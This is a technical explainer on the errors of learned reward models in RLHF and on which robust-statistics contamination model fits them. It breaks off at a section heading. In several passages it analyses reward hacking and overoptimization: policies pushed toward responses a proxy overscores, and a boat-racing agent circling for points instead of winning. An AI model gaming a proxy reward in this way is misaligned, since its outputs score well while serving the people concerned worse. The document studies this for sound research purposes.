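# Which contamination model fits the errors of learned reward models

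## How reward models are trained, used and measured

A reward model is a neural network that gives numerical scores to an AI system's responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgements and then use it in place of the humans, because a language model in training produces far more responses than people could read. The score is a proxy reward, an estimate of the true reward, which is the value the response has for the people concerned. The two can differ, so training a language model to raise the proxy reward may lower the true reward.

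Robust statistics is the study of how to draw conclusions from data that is partly wrong. It describes the errors with several precise contamination models: a small share of the data may be arbitrary, all of it may be off by a limited amount, or an adversary may have chosen the errors. Each contamination model has its own methods. Which one fits reward models depends on how they go wrong, which depends on how developers build and use them.

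### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that this is often much easier than writing an ideal response from scratch. It gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check recent sources. The annotator prefers the second. The label records only which answer won, so it doesn't show whether the reason was the correct name or the polite caveat.

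To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the probabilities, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own.

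A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a small addition. In the common design, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the addition is a linear layer that maps the model's internal representation at the last token of the response to one number. In a model with 7 billion parameters, that representation might have 4,096 components. If the representation stayed fixed, training would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the representations of two responses, but in practice training changes the representation too.

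Errors can be in the labels, since people make mistakes, or in the function the network learns. That function can be wrong even if every label is right, because many functions fit a finite set of comparisons and the network has to score responses unlike any it has seen. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Classical robust statistics can help a lot with wrong labels, each of which is one bad data point among thousands, but an error like this one affects every apologetic response the model scores.

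### How the scores steer a policy

The language model that produces the responses is called the policy, and the version from which optimization starts is the reference policy. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This leaves the reference policy unchanged, but the selected responses in effect come from a new policy. The KL divergence between the two, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm), is conventionally taken to be log N − (N − 1)/N. Sixteen samples give about 1.8 nats, a thousand give about 5.9, and 60,000 give only about 10.

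Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy far from anything the annotators judged. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty and maximize

average proxy reward − τ × KL divergence from the reference policy,

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Lambert derives: it multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the total to one. The exponential makes extreme scores count for much more than average ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used a τ of 0.05 in their training runs. At that setting a one-point lead would, at the optimum, multiply a response's odds by e to the power of 20, or roughly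 485 million. Finite training runs stop well short of such a limit, but it shows the direction of the pull.

An update also needs a baseline, a notion of what score to expect. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to supply it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) dispenses with that network. As *OR Else* (2026) recounts, it first appeared in DeepSeekMath, and DeepSeek-R1 later applied it at larger scale. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response i receives an advantage:

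advantage(i) = (r(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.9, so the advantages are roughly −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. One wrong score changes the mean and standard deviation, and therefore the advantage of every other response in the group.

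The same formula works without a reward model. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can often replace it. This is a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs tests on the code, and returns 1 or 0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out GRPO in this form. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct, or none is, the scores do not differ and the policy learns nothing from the group. Some verifiers are also trained networks, but they learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect and need no comparisons. Verifiers also make errors. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, note that mathematical verifiers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer,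 and that no set of unit tests is complete.

### What accuracy measures

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing yields 50%. Much of the measure's popularity comes from the fact that it requires only preference labels, not access to the true reward.

RewardBench 2 is a harder variant with 1,865 prompts. In most categories, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. The best model that Malik and colleagues tested averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones, but 66.3% at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The Stanford AIMS Lab's database *Reward Modeling* has results for 188 models and still lists the benchmark as unsaturated.

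Accuracy varies a good deal between benchmarks. One model from the same family, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 78.4% on RewardBench 2. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports 93.7% on the first RewardBench, 82.6% on RM-Bench and 73.4% on JudgeBench. Where the right answer depends on a particular user's tastes, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found no model above 76% in any domain. So there is no single number to use in a statistical theory as the share of scores that are wrong.

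Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, regardless of how large the score gap was or whether the policy would ever write the response. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with the improvement it produced, using another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Training does not push the policy towards responses that score below its own average. Forgiving mistakes in which every rejected response fell below that average usually raised the correlation, but never above 0.4.

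Earlier papers reported similar results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models of similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to give worse results after training.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling, letting each choose among 16 candidate responses, and found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with performance on the downstream tasks. The correlation largely disappeared with PPO. Reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies, while some of the highest scorers did badly because they were trained from a different base model than the policy. The two methods likely differ because best-of-N with 16 samples only picks among responses the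 reference policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses the benchmark does not cover.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring what happens in those places with human labellers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

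At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing, the stage known as overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fit the gold score:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the loss that eventually overtakes it, and each method has its own values. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Its slope is infinite at the origin, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small d. They chose the best-of-N form on data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it on samples of up to 60,000, so they were testing a prediction and not only a fit.

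Larger proxies had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve and did not raise it, though the team thought this result might depend on their settings.

The gold model's labels always matched its scores, so no label in the experiment was wrong. All of the decline came from the function that the proxy had learned. The experiment leaves out a further gap that exists with real annotators, between what they choose and what they want.

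*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the gold-model design to study whether using several reward models at once reduces overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, so overoptimization also occurs without such a model.

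Gao and colleagues could not cleanly describe the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They propose that the achievable gain grows as the square root of the allowed KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If this law held exactly and data were the limiting factor, doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. The law fits the measured peaks well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, though a plain logarithm fits nearly as well at 0.990. The pattern also held when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels, with a slightly looser fit.

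Their theory assumes a proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. The average proxy reward and the average true reward are then equal under any policy, so optimization may stop raising the true reward but cannot lower it. A falling gold score therefore means the trained network's scores are too high, on average, for the responses the policy has moved towards.

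Gao and colleagues had already considered why true reward eventually falls as proxy reward rises. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy reward also selects partly for noise. The expected gain in true reward is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, true reward is expected to rise half as much as proxy reward. This fraction is never negative, so such noise can flatten the curve but cannot bend it downwards. Either the noise has some other distribution, or the errors are not independent noise. The team leaned towards the second explanation and suspected that the policy drifts out of the range the comparisons cover. For example, a proxy may learn within that range that longer answers are better, then keep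 rewarding length after it stops helping. The curves alone do not show whether this explanation is correct.

Guessing wrong about the kind of error in a reward model can lower the true reward that training achieves. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares several methods by their peak gold reward. Ordinary GRPO reached 1.27, while a standard robust method, which optimizes for the worst reward function within a set distance of the learned one, reached 0.79. What kind of error makes true reward rise, peak and fall, and which remedy does it call for?

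## Three models of error from robust statistics

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gave three reasons why data never fit a statistical model exactly. Measurements have small inaccuracies such as rounding, some values are gross errors such as a misplaced decimal point, and the model itself may be only an approximation. From reports he had collected, Hampel concluded that 5–10% of the values in an ordinary data set are wrong.

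Data can contain small errors in every value, as from rounding, or a large error in one value, as from a misplaced decimal point. A method that works well for one kind of error can fail badly for the other, so robust statistics uses separate contamination models. Each model specifies which values can be wrong and by how much, which makes it possible to prove a limit on how far off an estimate can be.

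### A small fraction is arbitrary

The standard model of gross errors goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. It assumes that the data come from a mixture of two distributions:

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

Each data point comes from G, the distribution of the clean data, with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from H, which can be any distribution. The contaminated fraction is ε (epsilon). If ε is 5% and a developer has 100,000 comparisons, about 5,000 of them are bad. Nothing marks these as bad, and they may well look like the clean ones, in which case inspection would not find them.

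In the epsilon-contamination model, a fraction epsilon of the data comes from an error distribution H, and the rest comes from a clean distribution G. G must satisfy some assumption, such as a known shape or a limited variance, because otherwise we could not distinguish an error from a rare but genuine value. Epsilon must also be below one half. At 50%, H could be a copy of G with a different mean, and nobody could tell from the data which half was clean.

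Huber's model only adds bad points. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of a modern textbook, also covers errors that remove good points, as might happen if annotators skipped the hardest prompts. If errors can replace a fraction ε of the clean distribution G, they can produce exactly the distributions within a total variation distance of ε from G. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

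### Everything is off by a limited amount

Under bounded perturbation every value may be wrong, but the errors have a limited size. For a response y,

proxy reward(y) = true reward(y) + e(y), where the size of e is at most δ (delta).

There are several ways to summarize the size of many errors in one number. The largest-error norm is the largest absolute error, so if it is δ, no score is off by more than δ. The summed-error norm is the sum of the absolute errors, sometimes with each response weighted by its probability, which makes the sum an average. Wasserstein distance, which some policy training methods use, is the smallest average distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into another.

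With ten scores and a δ of 1, the largest-error norm allows all ten scores to be off by 1. The unweighted summed-error norm allows one score to be off by 1, or all ten by 0.1. Wasserstein distance limits the average movement to 1, so one score may move by 10 if the other nine stay where they are. Among a thousand scores, one could move by 1,000. Wasserstein distance therefore allows rare large errors but still counts them by size, whereas epsilon-contamination counts a bad data point the same whether it is off by 10 or by a million.

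Whether a method is robust depends on the kind of error. The ordinary mean cannot move by more than δ under any of the three versions. The median, which is famous for its robustness, can move much further. Suppose 51 of 101 scores are 10 and the other 50 are 0, so the median is 10. If one score drops from 10 to 0, the Wasserstein distance is about 0.1 and the mean falls by about 0.1, but the median falls to 0.

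Contamination and bounded perturbation overlap when scores have a fixed range. If a verifier returns only 0 or 1, corrupting a fraction ε of its verdicts changes their average by at most ε, so the contamination is also a small perturbation on average. A reward model's scores usually have no fixed range.

Real data often contain a few gross errors and small errors throughout. Hampel used the Prohorov distance to measure both together. Two distributions are within a Prohorov distance of 0.05 if one can pair their values so that at least 95% of the pairs differ by no more than 0.05.

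Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, set a separate limit for each kind of error. They study contextual bandits, in which a learner repeatedly sees a situation, picks an action and observes the reward of that action only. With probability ε the observed reward is arbitrary. Otherwise,

observed reward = linear prediction + misfit + random noise, where the misfit is at most δ in absolute value.

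The hybrid model combines small deviations from a linear formula, which true rewards rarely follow exactly, with large errors in some rewards. It seems closer to a reward model than either part alone, since a network trained on finite data is likely to be slightly wrong nearly everywhere and very wrong in some places. In the hybrid, however, the large errors still occur at random.

### An opponent chooses the errors

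An adversarial model has to specify what the opponent knows, controls and wants. In strong contamination, the most common version, n data points first come from the clean distribution G. The opponent knows all of these points, G, and the method that will process the data. It then chooses up to a fraction ε of the points and replaces them with any values, aiming to push the estimate as far as possible from the truth.

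In Huber's model, an adversary may also choose H, but must do so before seeing the data and cannot choose which points to corrupt. For estimating a mean, these restrictions usually change only the constants. *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025), a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, compares strong contamination with data drawn from a distribution within total variation distance ε of G, which the adversary must also choose in advance. It treats those two as essentially equivalent for nearly all results in the field. Lecture notes from MIT even use "Huber contamination" as another name for strong contamination. In regression, however, the difference between Huber's model and strong contamination can be decisive, as a later example will show.

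A guarantee against a worst-case adversary also covers accidental errors, provided they affect no more than a fraction ε of the data. This fraction is the only limit on the adversary, so the guarantee does not cover an error that affects most of the data, however mild the error is.

Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, apply strong contamination to rewards. Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action from the rewards received. The opponent in their model knows the whole environment and everything the learner has observed, and can change all the rewards in a round. At any time, it can have corrupted at most a fraction ε of the rounds so far.

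In Maity and Mitra's example, one action always brings a reward of d and the other always brings −d. Suppose d is 1 and ε is 1%. If the opponent replaces 1% of the good action's rewards with −199, their average becomes 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1. Replacing 1% of the bad action's rewards with +199 raises their average to +1, and the learner prefers that action from then on. The opponent can do this without seeing the data. To limit the effect of extreme values, Maity and Mitra replace the average of past rewards with a trimmed mean.

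### Ten scores and four estimates

Much of robust statistics is about estimating a mean. This is relevant to training a neural network because each training step averages corrections computed from many examples. The University of Washington's *Robust optimization* (2025) uses robust mean estimates almost as a ready-made component in robust methods for regression, classification and other problems.

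Hampel compared several estimates on a classic data set of ten values. The five lowest are 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3, and the five highest are 1.3, 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6. Each value is the difference in the extra sleep that two drugs gave one patient, but the values can stand in for scores here. Textbooks had long used them as an example of normally distributed data, although 4.6 is plainly out of line with the rest.

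The mean is 1.58 and the median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, is 1.30. The 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest and the highest value and averages the other eight, which gives 1.40. The Huber estimate keeps every value but limits how hard any of them can pull. It is an example of an M-estimator, an estimate T that minimizes a summed loss:

ρ(x₁ − T) + ρ(x₂ − T) + … + ρ(x₁₀ − T)

If ρ squares its argument, T is the mean. If ρ takes the absolute value, T is the median. Huber's ρ is a compromise between these, with a parabola up to a distance k from zero and a straight line beyond it:

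- ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| is at most k
- ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 if |t| is larger

The slope of ρ is the pull that a value exerts on T. Under the squared loss, this pull grows without limit as the value gets farther from T, while under Huber's loss it stops growing once the distance reaches k. Here k is 0.89, which is 1.5 times a median-based measure of spread. The values 2.4 and 4.6 each pull T upwards by 0.89, and 0.0 pulls it downwards by 0.89. The other seven values pull by their full distances from T, and the pulls balance at T = 1.38.

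Now suppose a misplaced decimal point turns the score of 4.6 into 460. The mean rises to 47.12, but the other estimates don't change, because 4.6 was already so far out that moving it further doesn't affect them. An opponent who could see the scores would do more damage by replacing the lowest one.

| Estimate | Original scores | 4.6 becomes 460 | 0.0 becomes 460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.58 | 47.12 | 47.58 |
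| 10% trimmed mean | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.88 |
| Huber estimate | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.62 |
| Median | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.35 |

Hampel's influence function describes this sensitivity in general. It takes a distribution F, adds a tiny fraction ε of contamination at a single value x, and divides the change in the estimate by ε:

influence(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εPₓ) − T(F)] / ε

Here Pₓ is the distribution that always gives x, and T(F) is the estimate for the distribution F. For the mean, the influence is x minus the mean, which has no upper limit. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, the influence levels off at about 1.25 for the median, 1.60 for the 10% trimmed mean and 1.73 for a Huber estimate with k = 1.5. Multiplying the influence by a small fraction of errors ε gives the approximate shift in the estimate, so 1% of errors can shift the median by about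 0.0125.

By this measure the median is the safest choice, but with clean, normal data it needs over 50% more observations than the mean for the same precision. Hampel puts the efficiency of the trimmed mean and the Huber estimate at about 95%, so they need only about 5% more. That fits the aim of the field, which Loh (2025) describes in *Short course on robust statistics* as reliability under small deviations from a model without much loss of efficiency.

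Even mild contamination can make a robust estimator's advantage over the mean larger than the efficiency it loses on clean data. Hampel cites a calculation by the statistician John Tukey in which 10% of the data have three times the spread of the rest, with no extreme values. The mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, while that of a 6% trimmed mean stays above 95%.

How small k should be depends on how much contamination one expects. Huber's estimate has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples if k, measured in standard deviations of the clean normal data, satisfies an equation given in TU Berlin's *Robust Estimation*:

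2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(−k) the probability of a value below −k. For 1% contamination k comes to about 1.9, and for 10% to about 1.1. The result assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. If they mostly point upwards, as when a reward model gives too much credit, they also shift the estimate, and a criterion based on variance does not count that shift.

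The influence function covers tiny amounts of contamination. The breakdown point covers larger amounts and is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, since one bad value is enough in a data set of any size. The 10% trimmed mean breaks down at about 10%. If 4.6 becomes 460 and 2.4 also becomes 240, trimming removes only one of the two bad values and the estimate jumps to 31.1. The median and the Huber estimate stay at 1.30 and 1.38. The median of ten scores stays bounded with four arbitrary values but not with five, and its breakdown point of one half is the highest possible.

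A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error is bounded, so the error can still be large. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* illustrates this with multidimensional data. The median taken separately for each component has a breakdown point of one half in any number of dimensions d, but its total error can grow to the order of ε√d. For a representation with 4,096 components, √d is 64. The Tukey median, a point chosen to be central from every direction, has a breakdown point of only one third for normal data under Huber's model, but its error is of order ε in any dimension. Computing it exactly is intractable in general. For decades the known methods were either slow or inaccurate in high dimensions, and efficient algorithms with error bounds that do not grow with the dimension appeared only in recent years.

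### When the inputs are wrong too

Regression predicts an output y from an input x, and either can be wrong. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to ten data points on the line y = x, with inputs from 1 to 10. The correct slope is 1. If the last output changes from 10 to 10,000, least squares gives a slope of about 260, while Huber's loss with k = 1 gives 1.04. If the last input changes to 10,000 instead, both methods give a slope of about 0.001.

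Huber's loss fails in the second case because it limits only part of the pull. For a slope w, the fitted line has to satisfy

ψ(y₁ − wx₁)x₁ + ψ(y₂ − wx₂)x₂ + … + ψ(y₁₀ − wx₁₀)x₁₀ = 0

where ψ is the slope of ρ and never exceeds k in size. Its multiplier, the input, has no such limit. The nine good points together can pull with a force of at most 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45, and the bad one can pull with a force of 10,000. Once the line has swung round to the bad point, that point fits almost perfectly and the good ones look like the errors. Statisticians call a point with such an extreme input a leverage point.

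The same distinction applies to training on comparisons. A flipped preference is an output error, which a loss function that limits the influence of large output errors can often handle. A response unlike any other in the data has an unusual representation inside the network, so it is an input outlier, and such a loss function does not protect against it.

Sometimes no method can help. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a fraction ε of the inputs are 1 and all others are 0. The true slope is either R or −R. A data point with input 0 has output 0 in both cases, so only the inputs of 1 carry any information. With 100,000 data points and ε = 1%, there are 1,000 such points. What happens next depends on the opponent's powers:

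- If the opponent can corrupt only outputs, and only at random places, about 10 of the 1,000 informative points are wrong and the slope remains obvious.
- If the opponent can choose the places, all 1,000 informative outputs can change sign, and a slope of R looks exactly like a slope of −R.
- If the places are random but the opponent can change inputs too, nearly 1,000 uninformative points can become inputs of 1 with the wrong sign. The learner then sees about as many points for R as for −R.

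In the last two cases, any method has an average squared error at least of order εR². The example depends on a rare input that matters a great deal. If the clean inputs are well spread out and ε is small, robust regression can tolerate some corrupted inputs. In at least some settings, filtering out suspicious inputs and then applying Huber's loss to the rest is enough.

Chen and colleagues also show that M-estimators can do worse than the best possible method even when all inputs are correct. In their example, most inputs are small and a few rare ones are large. The opponent corrupts outputs at the common inputs, which tilts the fitted line enough to cause large errors at the rare ones. With noise of standard deviation σ and true outputs as large as R, every M-estimator with a convex loss, including Huber's, has a squared error of at least order ε³Rσ. The best possible squared error is about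 ε²σ². For ε = 1%, the convex methods do worse once R exceeds roughly 100σ.

Their own method alternates between fitting a line by least squares and lowering the weight of points that fit badly. The weights must preserve nearly all the spread of the inputs in every direction, so the method cannot discard rare inputs just because they fit badly. This works because random corruption leaves most of the points in any direction intact. An error that affected every response of one type would violate that assumption.

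### The error that no method can remove

Some error remains no matter how good the method is or how much data there is. The University of Washington's notes on lower bounds prove this with two distributions. Suppose 1% of the scores are contaminated and the clean scores are known only to have a standard deviation of at most 1. In distribution A, every score is 0. In distribution B, 99% of the scores are 0 and 1% are 10. The mean of B is 0.1 and its variance is 0.01 × 100 − 0.1² = 0.99, so both distributions satisfy the limit on standard deviation.

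Suppose that 99% of the observed scores are 0 and 1% are 10. The clean distribution could be B, with every score correct, or A, with every 10 an error. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimator gives the same answer. But the true mean is 0.1 under B and 0 under A, so the answer is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases, however much data we collect.

For any ε and any standard deviation σ, distribution B puts a fraction ε of its scores at σ/√ε and the rest at zero. Its mean is then σ√ε and its variance is σ²(1 − ε), so no estimator can guarantee an error below σ√ε/2. A trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. The University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) gives this result for a trimmed mean that drops a fraction 2ε at each end. Without a limit on the variance, B could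 put 1% of its scores at a million or any higher value, and the error would have no bound.

Contamination leaves the mean much less uncertain when the data are normally distributed, because values ten standard deviations from the mean practically never occur. The opponent has to make one normal distribution look like another with a slightly different mean. If the means are a small distance s apart, the total variation distance between the distributions is about 0.4s/σ. Huber contamination can make two distributions indistinguishable when that distance is at most about ε, so the means can differ by about 2.5εσ. Any estimator must then have an error of at least half that, about 1.25εσ, for one of the two distributions. The University of Washington's proof shows that the median's error is at most about 2.5εσ with enough data.

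With 1% contamination, the unavoidable error is thus about 0.0125 standard deviations for normal data and at least 0.05 if only the variance is bounded. The ratio between the two grows as the data get cleaner, because reducing the contamination a hundredfold divides the error for normal data by 100 but the bound for the other case by only 10. An intermediate case is clean data with a bounded fourth moment (the average fourth power of the distance from the mean), for which the error is of order ε to the power of 3/4.

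The square-root limit also applies to learning from rewards. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, study temporal-difference learning, which estimates the long-term value of a fixed policy from the rewards it receives. Under Huber contamination, an opponent can steer the ordinary algorithm to any answer. Their robust version reduces the average squared error to order ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data. They also prove that no method can avoid a squared-error term of order ε, which corresponds to an error of order √ε.

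These limits concern averages, on which rare scores have little effect. In the example with distributions A and B, the two explanations of the data differ by only 0.1 in the mean score but by 10 in the highest. The same uncertainty therefore matters far more for a method that picks the highest-scoring response.

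## From estimating an average to choosing the highest score

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both favour the responses with the highest scores. To see what each contamination model implies for these methods, we need to restate it as a claim about a function that gives a score to every possible response:

- Under bounded perturbation, every proxy reward is within δ of the true reward.
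- Under epsilon-contamination, proxy rewards are arbitrary on a set of responses that the reference policy produces with probability ε, and correct everywhere else. Call the responses in this set corrupt.
- Under adversarial error, an opponent decides which scores are wrong and by how much.

Bad values in a data set arise separately, and more observations of the same thing help to expose them. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) studies a learner that looks for the best of several options when some observations of each option are arbitrary. The learner cannot estimate an option's mean, but it can estimate the median, with an unavoidable bias and a sampling error that shrinks as observations accumulate. A reward model, by contrast, gives a corrupt response the same wrong score every time, so scoring the response again adds no information.

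### When every score is nearly right

Under bounded perturbation, taking the highest score costs little. Let A be the response with the highest proxy reward and B the one with the highest true reward. A's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus δ. A's proxy reward is at least as high as B's, which is at least B's true reward minus δ. Therefore

true reward(A) ≥ true reward(B) − 2δ.

The loss reaches 2δ if the reward model scores A too high by δ and B too low by δ. It cannot exceed 2δ, however many candidates there are.

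The same argument applies to policies, because any policy's average proxy reward is within δ of its average true reward. While the proxy reward keeps rising, the true reward cannot fall more than 2δ below its earlier peak, so bounded perturbation with a small δ predicts no large overoptimization. If the gold score in an experiment falls 1 point from its peak while the proxy score is still rising, some proxy scores must be off by at least half a point. Since adding a constant to all scores for a prompt makes no difference, δ here means the largest error that remains after choosing the constants that make it as small as possible.

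Robust optimization selects the same policy as ordinary optimization in this case. Suppose a developer wants the policy that does best under the worst reward function within δ of the learned one. For every policy, the worst function lowers all scores by δ, which lowers the policy's average by exactly δ. The best policy is therefore still the greedy one, which always gives the top-scoring response.

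This result depends on the largest-error norm. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that planning for the worst reward function within a distance δ is equivalent to subtracting δ times the size of the policy from the ordinary objective. How the policy's size is measured depends on how the errors are measured. For the largest-error norm, the size is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is always 1. If δ instead limits the square root of the summed squared errors, the size is the square root of the summed squared probabilities, which is smaller for a policy that varies its responses. Suppose two responses have scores of 10 and 9, and δ is 2. Always giving the first guarantees a reward of 8 under either norm. No policy guarantees more under the largest-error norm, but giving the first response 69% of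 the time guarantees about 8.2 under the squared-error norm.

Known failures don't look like bounded perturbation with a small δ. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) rejected the assumption that observed rewards are always close to true ones, because it fits none of their examples. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning boat would have.

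A limit on the average error would be a much weaker condition, since it still allows a rare response to be far off.

### When a few scores are arbitrary

Like the mean, the maximum has a breakdown point of zero, since one wrong score can become the highest in a sample of any size. The median can serve as a robust substitute for the mean, but the maximum has no such substitute, because the best response is itself an extreme value. A developer who discards the highest of 64 scores as suspicious loses the best response whenever that score was right. Taking the second-highest score instead doesn't help much, because a wrong score can just as easily come second.

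If ε is 1%, a sample of N responses contains at least one corrupt response with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15% for 16 samples, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256. The harm depends on the direction of the error. If the reward model scores corrupt responses too low, best-of-N passes over them and loses little, since many other responses remain. If it scores them above all other responses, best-of-N returns a corrupt response whenever the sample contains one.

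Errors of this kind can make true reward rise and then fall as N grows. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% of responses are corrupt. The corrupt responses are no better or worse on average than the rest, but they always get the highest scores. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then 0.99^N times the expected maximum of N draws from that distribution.

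| N | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a corrupt response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 15% | 1.50 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% | 1.23 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 92% | 0.22 |

True reward peaks at about 1.53, near N = 22. If corrupt responses were worse than average, it would eventually drop below its starting point. The height of the peak depends on the tails of the true reward, but the eventual decline does not.

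Reinforcement learning can train the policy to produce the corrupt responses directly. A policy that produces only these, in the same proportions as the reference policy, makes each of them 100 times as likely. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/ε), or about 4.6 nats, less than half of what best-of-N reaches with 60,000 samples. If the corrupt responses had a total probability of one in a million, the divergence would still be only 13.8 nats.

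The usual KL penalty does little to prevent this. At a τ of 0.05, the value used in the RewardBench 2 training runs, the penalty for 4.6 nats is 0.23 points of proxy reward. If all clean responses had the same score and corrupt ones scored half a point higher, the optimal policy would give a corrupt response over 99% of the time.

Developers don't know ε, but they can estimate how often a reward model ranks a pair of responses wrongly. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, build a guarantee on this pairwise error rate, which they prefer to average squared error because it doesn't change when all scores double. They judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its response is truly better than one from the reference policy. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as before. From this they derive that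 its win rate falls short of any comparison policy's by at most about

N × error rate × log(1/error rate),

plus a term that is small if the reference policy covers the comparison policy's responses well. They also prove that, with a well-chosen N, best-of-N is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee for any method that only samples and scores.

The bound is loose for real reward models. With an error rate of 10% and a constant of one, it exceeds 1 at N = 5, even though a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. Win rate also doesn't measure how bad a losing response is, so a disastrous response counts as one loss, the same as a slightly inferior one.

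### Choosing at random from the top

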